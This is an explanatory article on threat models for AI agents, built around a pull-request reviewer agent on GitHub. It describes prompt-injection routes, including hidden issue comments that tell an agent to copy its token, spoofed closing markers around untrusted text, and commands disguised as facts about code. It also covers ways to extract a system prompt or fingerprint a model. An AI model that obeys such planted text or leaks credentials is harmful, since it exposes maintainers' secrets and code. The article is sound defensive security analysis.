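# What AI threat models assume the attacker knows: public code, visible repositories and limited credentials

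## What is a threat model, and why does it say what the attacker knows and can do?

A threat model specifies what a system protects, against which attackers, and under which assumptions. Engineers wrote threat models for computer networks long before they wrote them for AI. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, tell writers of internet standards to describe the attacker's information, computing power and control of the system. Similarly, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask people who defend machine-learning models to describe the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Both lists apply to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that their output causes actions.

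### A reviewer on a public repository

The maintainers of an open-source project on GitHub, a code-hosting site, might set up an agent to review pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the project's repository, and on most public projects anyone with an account can submit one. Each new pull request triggers a workflow, an automation file in the repository that lists which events start a job, what the job runs and which permissions it has. The job starts the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the model's input from the maintainers' instructions and the text of the pull request, runs the tools the model calls, and posts the review as a comment.

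Posting requires a credential, a secret or account right that lets its holder act, which here is a repository token. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, report that agents on GitHub commonly hold such a token and that any account can trigger many of these agents. The agent may also have easier access to the token than the maintainers realise. In one workflow that *GitInject* (2026) examines, the step that fetches the code leaves a copy of the token in a settings file that the agent can read.

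The token, the code and the trust that contributors place in the reviews are all assets, meaning things worth protecting. An attacker's goal is to harm an asset, for example by getting hold of the token or making the agent praise a change that contains a backdoor. The attacker's knowledge is whatever they know about the system (the workflow file, the wording of the instructions, the model in use), and their access is whatever they can do to it, such as submit a pull request. An attacker can easily have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a stranger who has read every file in the repository may know the whole design but be unable to change any of the files.

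GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a handbook page from another code-hosting company, recommends drawing the system and marking its trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Threats typically appear at these boundaries. In the reviewer, the most important boundary is inside the model's input, between the maintainers' instructions and a stranger's pull request. The model receives both as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in this input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when, as here, the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else.

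### A claim that someone can test

Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, claims about a defence tend to be either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If the maintainers announce only that their reviewer is secure, their claim could be either. It is false if it covers every attack, because a thief who takes a maintainer's unlocked laptop can get at the token. But if the maintainers can answer that laptop theft doesn't count, and next month that hidden text doesn't either, no result will ever contradict them.

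Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe a system failing but can never observe that it is secure, because a system with a flaw nobody has used yet would have the same clean record as a secure one. He reports keeping a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes anyone who calls it unsafe.

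Naming the attacker turns the announcement into something with content:

> An attacker with knowledge K, access A and credentials C cannot reach goal G.

For the reviewer, one such claim might read:

- **K:** every file in the public repository, including the workflow and the instructions to the model.
- **A:** submitting pull requests and commenting on them, up to some number of attempts.
- **C:** an ordinary GitHub account with no role in the project.
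- **G:** obtaining the repository token.

One pull request that gives the stranger the token is enough to refute this claim, while a hundred harmless ones support it without proving it. Alpay and Alpay (2026) interpret their tests of language-model agents in *AgentSecBench* the same way: a violation shows insecurity in the game where it occurred, but the absence of violations certifies nothing beyond the tests.

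The word "cannot" is too strict for a language model, which samples its output and may refuse an injected instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. Alpay and Alpay instead compare the probability of a forbidden outcome when the attacker chooses the outside text with its probability when that text is harmless. They require the difference to stay below a bound ε for every computationally efficient attacker.

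This is also why A should include the number of attempts. If each pull request succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$ that is about 63%, so a reviewer that stops a single attempt 99% of the time is still poor protection against a stranger who can keep submitting pull requests.

C is separate from A because the agent holds a token that the attacker doesn't, and the attacker's text still reaches the agent. A claim that lists only what the attacker holds would omit the attacker's path through the agent.

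Published threat models often omit one of the four letters. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker very close to the one above: an outside user or low-privilege contributor who can create issues, submit pull requests or post comments, but cannot modify workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets. That covers A and C in detail, but they don't say what the attacker has read. Alpay and Alpay's plain-language threat model also omits knowledge, yet in their formal definition the attacker chooses the text as a function of the system's instructions, the user's request and the application's policy, so in effect the attacker has read all three. Someone who read only the plain-language version might assume the attacker knows much less.

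### Which attackers are stronger than which

Some claims of this form imply others. One attacker is at least as strong as another if it can carry out every attack the other can. Extra knowledge or an extra credential never makes an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it. For a given system and goal G, if no attack available to the stronger attacker reaches G, then no attack available to the weaker one does either. The same reasoning applies to claims about probability, because the stronger attacker's best attack succeeds at least as often as the weaker one's.

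*Modeling and Analyzing Security in the Presence of Compromising Adversaries* (Basin and Cremers, 2010) makes this idea precise for cryptographic protocols. It describes an attacker as a set of rules, each of which lets the attacker learn one kind of secret at certain moments, such as a long-term key after the conversation has ended or the random numbers generated during it. Adding a rule can add reachable states to the system but never remove them. A protocol keeps a session key secret if the attacker lacks the key in every reachable state where the conversation has finished, so secrecy against a set of rules implies secrecy against any subset. Carlini and colleagues use the same reasoning when they write that robustness against a white-box attacker, who knows the system's internals completely, implies robustness against a black-box attacker, who knows none of them, though the converse does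 not hold.

The argument is about all the attacks that exist, but a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that obscure a model's gradients, the slope information that many standard attacks follow. A tester with full knowledge of the model runs a standard attack and it fails, yet an attacker who can only send inputs and read labels may still recover enough about the gradients to succeed. The tester could have run that second attack too, so the failure of the standard attack did not establish white-box security.

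Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked, because each can do something the other can't. Rescorla and Korver describe one such pair from networking. An attacker who can read traffic but not send any can steal a password as it passes, while one who can send but not read can forge a connection by guessing sequence numbers.

The reviewer example has a similar pair of attackers if the maintainers publish the project's code but keep the harness private. A former contractor who wrote the harness knows how it assembles the model's input and which phrasings it acts on, but now has only an ordinary account. A documentation writer has permission to change files in the repository but has never looked at the harness. Both want to alter a file without anyone's approval.

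If the agent's token can only post comments, the contractor can't make the change, but the documentation writer can make it directly. Suppose instead that the token can write files, and that the maintainers require a second person's approval for every human change but exempt the agent. The contractor can then write a pull request that steers the agent into making the change. The documentation writer can't, because they would have to guess how the harness works. A maintainer who has ruled out an attack by one of them therefore still can't rule out an attack by the other.

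If the harness were also public, the documentation writer could learn everything the contractor knows from an afternoon's reading, and would then be the stronger attacker in every respect. Publishing the design makes attackers easier to rank because they then differ only in what they can do and what they hold.

### What the statement is for

Designers use the threat model's description of the attacker first to choose defences. A rule that starts the reviewer only for pull requests from project members shuts out strangers completely but does nothing against an attacker who is a member. Wang and colleagues looked at 1,033 ready-made workflow components marketed as AI-assisted and found that only 21 offered an explicit control over who may trigger them. The low share partly reflects the 301 components that turned out not to use a language model at all. A missing control of this kind is a serious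 gap if the threat model includes strangers, as it nearly always should for a public repository.

Testers need the statement because it sets what they may do and what counts as winning. Alpay and Alpay let the attacker write the documents and tool results that an agent reads, but not change the system's instructions or the code that scores the test. The attacker wins if the model reveals a planted secret, emits a particular marker or selects a forbidden action. Because these rules are specific, somebody else can rerun the test.

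Unless the threat model says what the attacker knows and can do, two correct results can seem to contradict each other. HMQV, a protocol by which two parties agree on a secret key, has a published security proof, yet Basin and Cremers used an automated tool to find an attack on it. Both results are correct because they assume different attackers. The proof covers an attacker who can read the temporary private keys in a machine's memory, while the attack needs an intermediate value from the computation of the shared key. The attack doesn't work on an implementation that does all of its computing inside tamper-proof hardware.

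The same reasoning applies when deciding whether a reported flaw is in scope. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside a defence's stated threat model does not break the defence, though it can be valuable research because it may show that the defence has little practical use. Under the claim above, the reviewer would treat a report that a stranger's pull request can extract the token as in scope, but not a report that an administrator can print it.

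Wang and colleagues apply such a boundary on a large scale. They exclude attacks that need a compromised GitHub, a compromised machine running the job or an escape from its sandbox. Their tool flagged 519 potential flaws in 13,392 workflows, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable under their threat model. That number would be different for another attacker. Maintainers may also disagree about whether they need to defend against this one. The researchers prioritised 187 cases for disclosure. At the time of writing, maintainers had responded to 26 and had accepted or fixed 24 of those. The lack of response to the other 161 is hard to interpret.

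### Attackers assumed too weak or too strong

Suppose the reviewer's maintainers assume that strangers don't know the agent exists. They test it on some ordinary pull requests and one containing a stock phrase that tells the model to ignore its instructions, and they see nothing alarming. They have only tested against an attacker who hasn't read the workflow file, which is public.

Some real attackers do read the target's workflow. In about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks on other people's agents. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agents, and about one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the researchers take as proof that the attacker had read the workflow. An attacker could instead learn a tool's name from a product's documentation, but would be less likely to find an output field specific to one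 project there.

In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report against Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. The report contained a comment that GitHub does not display. It addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role and told it to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might leak it. Attacks like this are rare. A census found about one in 3.3 million items, but it covered only hidden text and would have missed an injection written in plain view.

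Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call withstanding such an attacker an absolute bare minimum. For image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and query the model.

Assuming the strongest attacker imaginable doesn't help to compare defences, because that attacker defeats all of them, even though any defence that did hold would also hold against weaker attackers. If the reviewer's attacker controls a maintainer's account and the machine that runs the job, that attacker can take the token even if the harness strips hidden text and the agent runs in a sandbox. The maintainers then have no reason to prefer one defence to another. Carlini and colleagues make the same point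 with an attacker who is allowed to alter the model's weights directly, against whom no defence that works on the model's inputs could be meaningful. Rescorla and Korver exclude attackers who have already taken over one of the communicating computers because protection is then extraordinarily difficult, although they add that a good design can still limit the damage.

Herley's argument suggests that overestimating an attacker is harder to notice than underestimating one. A successful attack will eventually expose designers' mistake if they wrongly assume that an attacker can't do something, but no observation will ever show that they were wrong to assume an attacker can. So precautions accumulate, and nobody has evidence for dropping any of them or ranking them by importance. One practical response is GitLab's advice to its engineers to start with threats that are likely or would do serious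 damage, and not get distracted by a long list of obscure ones.

A threat model can still assume a very well-informed attacker. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the full design, a habit known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A stranger who has read all of the reviewer's code, prompt and configuration still has only an ordinary account and a box to type in, and a token that can only post comments is clearly better against that stranger than one that can rewrite the repository. A threat model becomes useless if it gives the attacker unlimited access or unlimited credentials.

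## How is an attacker's knowledge described and graded?

Most papers label an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or, for partial knowledge, grey-box. These labels work fairly well for a single model but less well for an agent, because an attacker may have read all of the agent's harness code and still know nothing about the model's weights.

### From ciphers to classifiers

Cryptographers traditionally graded attackers by the material they had. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, they also have some of the original messages, and in a chosen-plaintext attack, they can obtain the encryption of any message they like. All three attackers normally know the encryption algorithm but not the key.

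Cryptographers call an attacker black-box if the attacker sees only what goes into the cipher and what comes out. Chow, Eisen and colleagues introduced a white-box attacker in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002). This attacker controls the machine running the cipher and can watch and alter every step. Someone who can only measure the machine's running time or power consumption is a grey-box attacker.

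The labels changed meaning when machine-learning researchers adopted them. In machine learning, a black-box attacker may not know what kind of model they are attacking, whereas in cryptography they would know the system's design.

An early framework for machine learning avoided the labels. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and then derived the attacker's strategy from those three. In a later notation, the attacker looks for

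$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, such as a malicious file, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of altered versions the attacker can produce. $A$ measures how well an altered version serves the attacker's goal, and $\theta$ is what the attacker knows. The attacker has to calculate $A$ from $\theta$. If $\theta$ is incomplete, they can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, but the input that works best against the substitute may fail against the real target.

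*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) splits the attacker's knowledge, $\theta$, into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. It distinguishes perfect, limited and zero knowledge, and notes that even a zero-knowledge attacker knows something, such as the classifier's task.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the taxonomy that many people now use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also keep knowledge separate from capability. They point out that reading a system's data or source code can help an attacker who can't change either. They define the three labels for predictive models as follows:

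- **White-box:** full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training).
- **Black-box:** minimal knowledge or none, though the attacker may be able to send queries.
- **Grey-box:** anything in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or both of those but not the training data.

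In this scheme, knowledge of the defences counts as white-box, and so do adaptive attacks, which are designed with that knowledge to defeat the defences.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. That is reasonable for a classifier behind a company's website. But anyone can download the code of an open-source agent about as easily as they can query it, so an attacker knows nothing about such an agent only if they haven't looked at its code.

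The NIST report covers generative AI separately, with sections on attackers' goals and capabilities but none on their knowledge. Its section on agents is two paragraphs long. Anyone writing a threat model for an agent therefore has to use labels meant for classifiers.

### What there is to know about an agent

An agent has many more parts than a classifier, and an attacker may know any one of them without knowing the rest. The table below lists nine things an attacker might know about the pull-request reviewer. It assumes the maintainers run an open-source harness on GitHub-supplied machines and call a commercial model over the internet. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the harness puts before everything else in the model's input.

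| Item | Status in the reviewer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Public | The workflow file names the model |
| Model weights | Hidden | Only the model's provider has them |
| System prompt | Public, except for anything the provider adds | The maintainers keep their instructions in the repository |
| Tool list | Public | The harness code defines the tools and the workflow file enables them |
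| Harness code | Public | The harness is open source |
| Workflow settings | Mostly public, the rest discoverable by probing | A few settings, such as whose pull requests need approval before a job starts, are outside the repository's files |
| Defences | Public in the harness, discoverable by probing at the provider | A stranger can see which inputs the model refuses |
| User's task | Public | Every run has the same task, which is to review the pull request |
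| Local environment | Discoverable by probing, except for the values of secrets | Comments and error messages mention file paths and installed software |

If an attacker either knows or doesn't know each of the nine items, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations. "White-box" and "black-box" each describe one, and "grey-box" covers the other 510. The term applies both to a stranger who has read everything marked public in the table and to one who knows only which company's model the reviewer uses.

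*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) addressed a version of this problem before agents existed by replacing the single label with four dimensions. Three describe what the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, and the fourth describes which features the attacker can alter. NIST cites this framework in its definition of grey-box attacks.

The entries in the table also depend on how people use the agent. A developer might run the same harness and model as an assistant on a laptop. The harness code would still be public, but an attacker who plants text in a repository would no longer know what the developer will ask for or what else is on the laptop.

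If the maintainers kept the harness private, attackers could still discover its code and tool list by probing, which can take little effort. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines a proprietary assistant that diagnoses GitHub issues and proposes fixes when a repository owner adds a special tag. The assistant's comments contained detailed feedback even when an injection had failed. Because anyone could use the assistant, attackers could also refine their wording in their own repositories before targeting a more valuable one. Limiting the number of attempts against the target would therefore not limit how much an attacker could learn.

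Knowledge gained this way can change an attacker's label during an attack. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to queries to work out its parameters or build a functional equivalent, is often a step towards a stronger grey-box or white-box attack. The same is true of extracting a system prompt. It's therefore useful to separate what the attacker knows at the start from what they could find out, and to describe how much effort that would take.

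### What five papers assume

Researchers who study agents make quite different assumptions about knowledge, even when they study similar attacks. Four more papers from 2026 can be compared with the penetration tests:

- Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, built a system that searches an agent's repository for a path an attacker could use and then tries the attack.
- Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, automated the search for reusable weaknesses in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.
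- Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, tested whether the layout of a repository affects prompt injection.
- Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 earlier studies.

| Paper | Label | What the attacker knows | What the attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Black-box | The assistant's comments, pull requests and visible side effects | The model's internal state and prompts |
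| Liang and colleagues | White-box, for the auditor | Source code, configuration, dependencies and documentation | Where the flaw is |
| Mao and colleagues | None | The task, the agent under attack, its public tool interface and any exposed files | Model internals, private instructions and safety logic |
| Day and colleagues | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Three levels of attacker | Not stated | Contents of private repositories, at the lowest level |

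"Black-box" has no settled meaning here. The attacker in the penetration test counts as black-box because they cannot see the model's prompts or internal state. Yet this attacker can read the target repository's code and knows that the assistant will read an issue once somebody tags it. Liang and colleagues use the term for methods that only interact with a running target, and say that grey-box tests usually reveal where to put the injection or how the task is structured. By their usage, the attacker in the penetration test is arguably grey-box, because the product's description shows where to put the injection.

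The meaning of "white-box" also varies. The NIST definition includes knowledge of the model's architecture and training data. *AgentXploit* gives its auditor the agent's repository and a copy of the agent to run, but doesn't list the model's weights or training data. An audit of an agent that calls a commercial model can therefore be white-box in *AgentXploit*'s sense even if nobody outside the provider has seen the model.

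*Agent Hacks Agents* does not label its attacker, and a label would be hard to choose. The attacker knows exactly which agent is the target and can inspect its tools, but cannot see its private instructions. By contrast, Alpay and Alpay formally define an attacker who has the system's instructions. If the two papers reported different success rates against the same agent, this difference in assumptions could explain some of the gap.

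A threat model can depend on what the attacker knows without stating it. Day and colleagues define their attacker as someone who can write or rename files in a repository that a developer later opens with a coding assistant. This attacker can't edit the system prompt or intercept traffic, but they don't say what the attacker knows about the assistant. One of their attacks puts instructions in AGENTS.md, and it helps the attacker to know that the harness loads this file automatically. Another imitates the markers that separate speakers in the target model's chat format, which an attacker would have little reason to try without knowing the model family. The injected text also mentions summarising the code, which is close to what the simulated developer asks for. A real attacker might guess all of this correctly, because many developers use the same few assistants for similar tasks, but the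 researchers knew the developer's request and didn't have to guess it.

Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can do. A first-level attacker can place content in repositories or on web pages, a second-level attacker can also publish tools or extensions, and a third-level attacker can also intercept network traffic. Maloyan and Namiot say the levels are in order of increasing sophistication, but a first-level attacker who has studied the harness may know far more about the agent than a third-level attacker who hasn't. This matters for their conclusions because they give a lot of weight to adaptive attacks, which require knowledge of the defence, and none of the three levels specifies whether the attacker has it.

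Testers may also know more than the attacker they are imitating. In the penetration test, they had the assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They say this sped up their analysis but was not necessary, and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information by interacting with the assistant. This is their judgement. They had the code when they found the flaws, so they did not measure what an attacker could find without it.

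In *AgentXploit*, the auditing system can read the repository, but it has to attack through the same interface as an outsider, and a separate program decides whether the attack succeeded. In the main test, the system gets no description of the vulnerability or of the function that contains it, so it still has to find the flaw in the source code.

According to the paper, the auditor's access does not represent that of a typical external attacker. However, all 12 systems tested are open source, so an outsider could read the same code and run a copy at home. The outsider would mainly lack the details of how a particular organisation had set up its copy.

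### Giving points for knowledge

Security evaluators can score attacks numerically instead of using the labels. Laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The evaluators' manual, ISO/IEC 18045, includes a method for calculating attack potential, the effort an attacker needs to find and exploit a flaw. Evaluators add up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment, with a higher total meaning a harder attack.

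In version 3.1 of the methodology, the points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information that the attack requires:

- **Public (0 points):** anyone can get it, for example from the internet.
- **Restricted (3 points):** the developer controls it and shares it with other organisations under non-disclosure agreements.
- **Sensitive (7 points):** only particular teams inside the developer's organisation have it.
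- **Critical (11 points):** only a few individuals have it, under very tight control.

The scale grades how closely guarded the information needed for an attack is, not how much the attacker knows. An attack that needs a single restricted detail gets the same 3 points as one that needs an entire restricted design, if neither needs anything more closely guarded. An evaluator can't give points for secrets that the attack doesn't require, so a developer gains nothing from hiding irrelevant details.

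Suppose an evaluator applies this method to a pull request that makes the reviewer reveal its token. The evaluator judges that an expert with an ordinary computer needs up to a week to develop the attack and less than a day of access to the live reviewer. At first the maintainers restrict access to the harness design, so the attacker has to obtain it, but later they publish it.

| Factor | Restricted design | Public design |
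|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (up to one week) | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise (expert) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment (standard) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** |
| **Attack potential required** | **Enhanced-Basic** | **Basic** |

Publishing the design lowers the score from 11 points to 8 and the rating from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. The bands are Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The product could pass the two least demanding levels of vulnerability assessment at 11 points, but none at 8, because even an attacker with Basic potential could succeed.

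Whether the band changes depends on the starting score. An attack that scored 13 with a restricted design would score 10 with a public one and stay Enhanced-Basic. Publication might also save the attacker time, but cutting the work from a week to a day would lower the score by only one more point. Publishing critical information would remove 11 points, so a score of 24 would fall to 13, from High to Enhanced-Basic.

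An attacker may also be able to get around the restriction. Evaluators can score several routes to the same flaw and keep the lowest total. An attacker who never obtains the restricted design might instead spend a second week experimenting on a copy of the reviewer in a private repository. Elapsed time then rises to 2 points and knowledge falls to 0, for a total of 9. That is only one point more than with a public design, and the rating is Basic either way.

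If the attacker can only experiment on the live reviewer, the second week adds more points, because access for up to a month counts as a moderate window of opportunity, worth 4 points instead of 1. This route then scores 12, so obtaining the restricted design is easier and the total stays at 11. In this example, keeping the design restricted changes the rating only if outsiders can't rehearse. Attackers could rehearse against the assistant in the penetration test because it was open to the public.

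All of these inputs are judgements. Another evaluator might decide that the attack requires only a proficient attacker rather than an expert, which would take 3 points off both columns of the table and make both ratings Basic. The method at least shows which judgement caused the difference.

### Assuming that the attacker knows

FIRST, an association of security response teams, takes another approach in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which organisations use to rate the severity of individual flaws. Under the version 4.0 specification, scorers assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its general configuration and default defences. Publishing the reviewer's design would therefore leave the CVSS base score unchanged, whereas it lowered the attack-potential score by 3 points.

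A Common Criteria laboratory assesses how much effort from an attacker a product would withstand, including the effort of finding out a restricted design. A CVSS base score has to apply to every installation of a product, whoever attacks it. If it depended on what a particular attacker had read, it would go out of date as soon as someone published a description of the flaw.

CVSS does allow for some secrets. In version 3.1, a scorer could rate an attack's complexity as high if the attacker had to gather details of the target's configuration, which fits awkwardly with the assumption that the attacker already knows the general configuration. Under the stricter version 4.0, the attacker must need a secret specific to the target, which the specification defines as information that no amount of reconnaissance could provide.

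Most of the nine items fail that test for the reviewer. The tool list and the maintainers' instructions are public, and an attacker can probe for the provider's filters. A new random string that the harness generates for each run, to mark where a stranger's text begins and ends, would pass if the attacker needed it in advance and couldn't see it. The weights might also pass, but an attacker who only has to write a persuasive pull request doesn't need them.

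CVSS scorers treat privileges separately from knowledge. They record the privilege level the attacker needs before the attack, from none to administrative control. Version 4.0 adds that an account people can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a required privilege if attackers can grant themselves the access as part of the attack. A stranger who signs up to GitHub and submits a pull request would therefore probably score as needing no privileges. Scorers don't count the agent's token here because the attacker doesn't hold it at the start. They would count it under impact, as part of the damage the attack can do.

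## Why assume that the architecture is public, and what can still be kept secret?

The assumption that attackers know the design is older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for ciphers that an army could use over the telegraph. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Another was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

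Together, these requirements make secrecy depend entirely on the key. Many soldiers had to handle the cipher system, so the enemy would eventually capture a copy or bribe someone who knew it. Replacing the system meant re-equipping and retraining everyone, but two correspondents could replace a key before their next message.

### The enemy knows the system

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) builds its mathematical theory of ciphers on the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon anticipated the objection that codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He replied that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually discover the system.

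He also pointed out that a designer can count the choice of system as part of the key. If the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers produced a message, they can give each one a probability and treat the choice as another unknown part of the key.

This makes it possible to estimate how much uncertainty a hidden design adds. A choice among three equally likely ciphers adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, while one extra random character from a 64-symbol alphabet adds 6. Hiding which of eight popular models the pull-request reviewer uses adds at most 3 bits, and an attacker can remove those by preparing for all eight. The estimate works less well for an entirely new design, because the attacker can't assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. Shannon accepted this, but held that the designer must still expect the attacker to learn the design eventually.

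In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, turned the idea into a rule for computer systems, which they called open design. The blog post *Friday Star Wars* reproduces the passage. The design should not be secret, and protection should depend on attackers lacking "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords". Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough.

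### Assuming a public design without publishing it

Kerckhoffs and Shannon advised designers to assume that attackers know the design, and Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to let other people see it. Maintainers can follow the first piece of advice without the second, although people often treat the two as one. Without publishing any of the code, they can claim that a stranger who has read the whole harness still can't obtain the repository token, and check that claim with testers who have read it.

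The security claim already covers an attacker who has read everything, so if it is true, publishing the harness can't make it false. But as Herley argued, nobody can observe that a system is secure, so the harness may contain a flaw that the testers missed. Keeping the harness private might delay an attacker who would find that flaw, but it might equally delay a friendly reviewer who would report it.

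Whether to publish therefore depends on who is likely to find the remaining flaws first and what they would do next. People can reasonably disagree about that for a particular project. Assuming that attackers know the design is reasonable either way, since a private design can leak at any time.

### What makes a good secret

Every system that lets some people in and keeps others out needs a secret somewhere. The ones that work best share four properties.

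- **Small:** few people and machines have to hold it, and they can keep it in one well-guarded place.
- **Random:** an attacker can't work it out from what they know about the system or its owners.
- **Checked exactly:** ordinary code compares what the attacker presents with the real secret and rejects anything that differs, however slightly.
- **Replaceable:** after a leak, the owners can issue a new one quickly and the old one stops working.

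A random 128-bit token has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of finding it.

A secret with many possible values can still be discovered if each use leaks a little of it. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has $26!$ keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English leave only one plausible solution, because every letter narrows down the key. A check that accepts only an exact match reveals much less, because a nearly correct guess fails in the same way as a completely wrong one.

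The table applies the four tests to things that people building agents often want to keep secret.

| Item | Small | Random | Checked exactly | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often within minutes |
| Model weights | No | No | No | No, short of training another model |
| System prompt | Fairly | No | No | Yes, but the new one can leak in the same way |
| Harness code | No | No | No | Only slowly |
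| Random marker around untrusted text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on every run |

An access token passes all four, so it makes sense for security to depend on it. An attacker who never sees the token might still steer an agent into using it, so even a good secret protects only against attackers who need to know it.

Model weights are worth guarding for other reasons. They cost a great deal to produce, and a thief can run the model privately and rehearse attacks without the provider noticing. But weights aren't login credentials, and the provider can't revoke a stolen copy, so a defence that works only while the weights are secret would fail permanently after one theft. Their size, many gigabytes, does make them harder to smuggle out of a building than a token.

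Maintainers can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, but a stranger who extracted the old prompt can try again, because the new one goes into the same model's input. A password in the prompt would have the same problem. It may be small and random, but the model can still repeat it, and no exact check prevents the attacker from seeing the model's answer.

Of the parts other than the weights, harness code is the hardest to keep secret. It is long, its developers wrote it to be understood, and if it runs on users' machines, every user has some form of it.

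### Random markers around untrusted text

The markers are harder to judge because they look much like a token. Suppose the reviewer's harness generates a fresh 128-bit string for each run and places it before and after the text of the pull request. The maintainers instruct the model to treat everything between the two copies as material to review and not to follow any instructions there.

If the marker were fixed, a stranger could copy it from the public code, write the closing marker in the middle of a pull request, and follow it with text that seems to come from the maintainers. Day and colleagues tried something similar with the standard markers that separate speakers in a chat format. A fresh random marker blocks this trick because the stranger has to write the pull request before the marker exists.

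That would be enough if ordinary code were processing the text. A program that saves everything between two markers to a database stops only at the exact closing marker, so no other wording can make it stop early. Email software separates the parts of a message in roughly this way.

A language model has no such routine. The instruction to ignore commands between the markers is itself text, which the model has learned to follow most of the time. The stranger therefore doesn't need the marker, and can write something between the markers that the model acts on anyway, such as a command disguised as a fact about the code that a careful reviewer would take into account.

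The attack can thus succeed even if the marker stays secret. Training a model to respect markers can usefully lower the success rate, but that rate has to be measured against attackers who know about the markers. Even at a low rate, a stranger who can make many attempts can eventually succeed.

Code can use the same random string in ways that do pass the third test. For example, a harness could block any comment containing the marker, which would catch a model that copies its input word for word. Because the check matches only the exact string, a model that paraphrases its instructions or writes them in another encoding would get past it.

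### How closed designs become known

An attacker who wants a hidden system prompt can start by asking for it. The prompt is part of the model's input, so a request to repeat, translate or summarise the earlier text may be enough. The model might invent a plausible prompt instead. The attacker can check for this by asking again in a new conversation, because an invented prompt tends to change more than a real one. Even if the model always refuses to reveal its prompt, the attacker can learn a lot from which other requests it accepts and which tools it mentions.

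An attacker can find out which model a product uses by sending the same questions to the product and to a list of known models, then looking for the closest match in wording, refusals and mistakes. Three well-chosen questions with yes-or-no outcomes could in principle distinguish eight candidates. In practice the attacker would need more, because answers vary from run to run and a system prompt changes the model's style.

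Companies also release their own designs by accident. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on npm, a public registry where developers download software. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links a program's published code back to the code its developers wrote. Within hours people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories, which collected tens of thousands of stars and forks.

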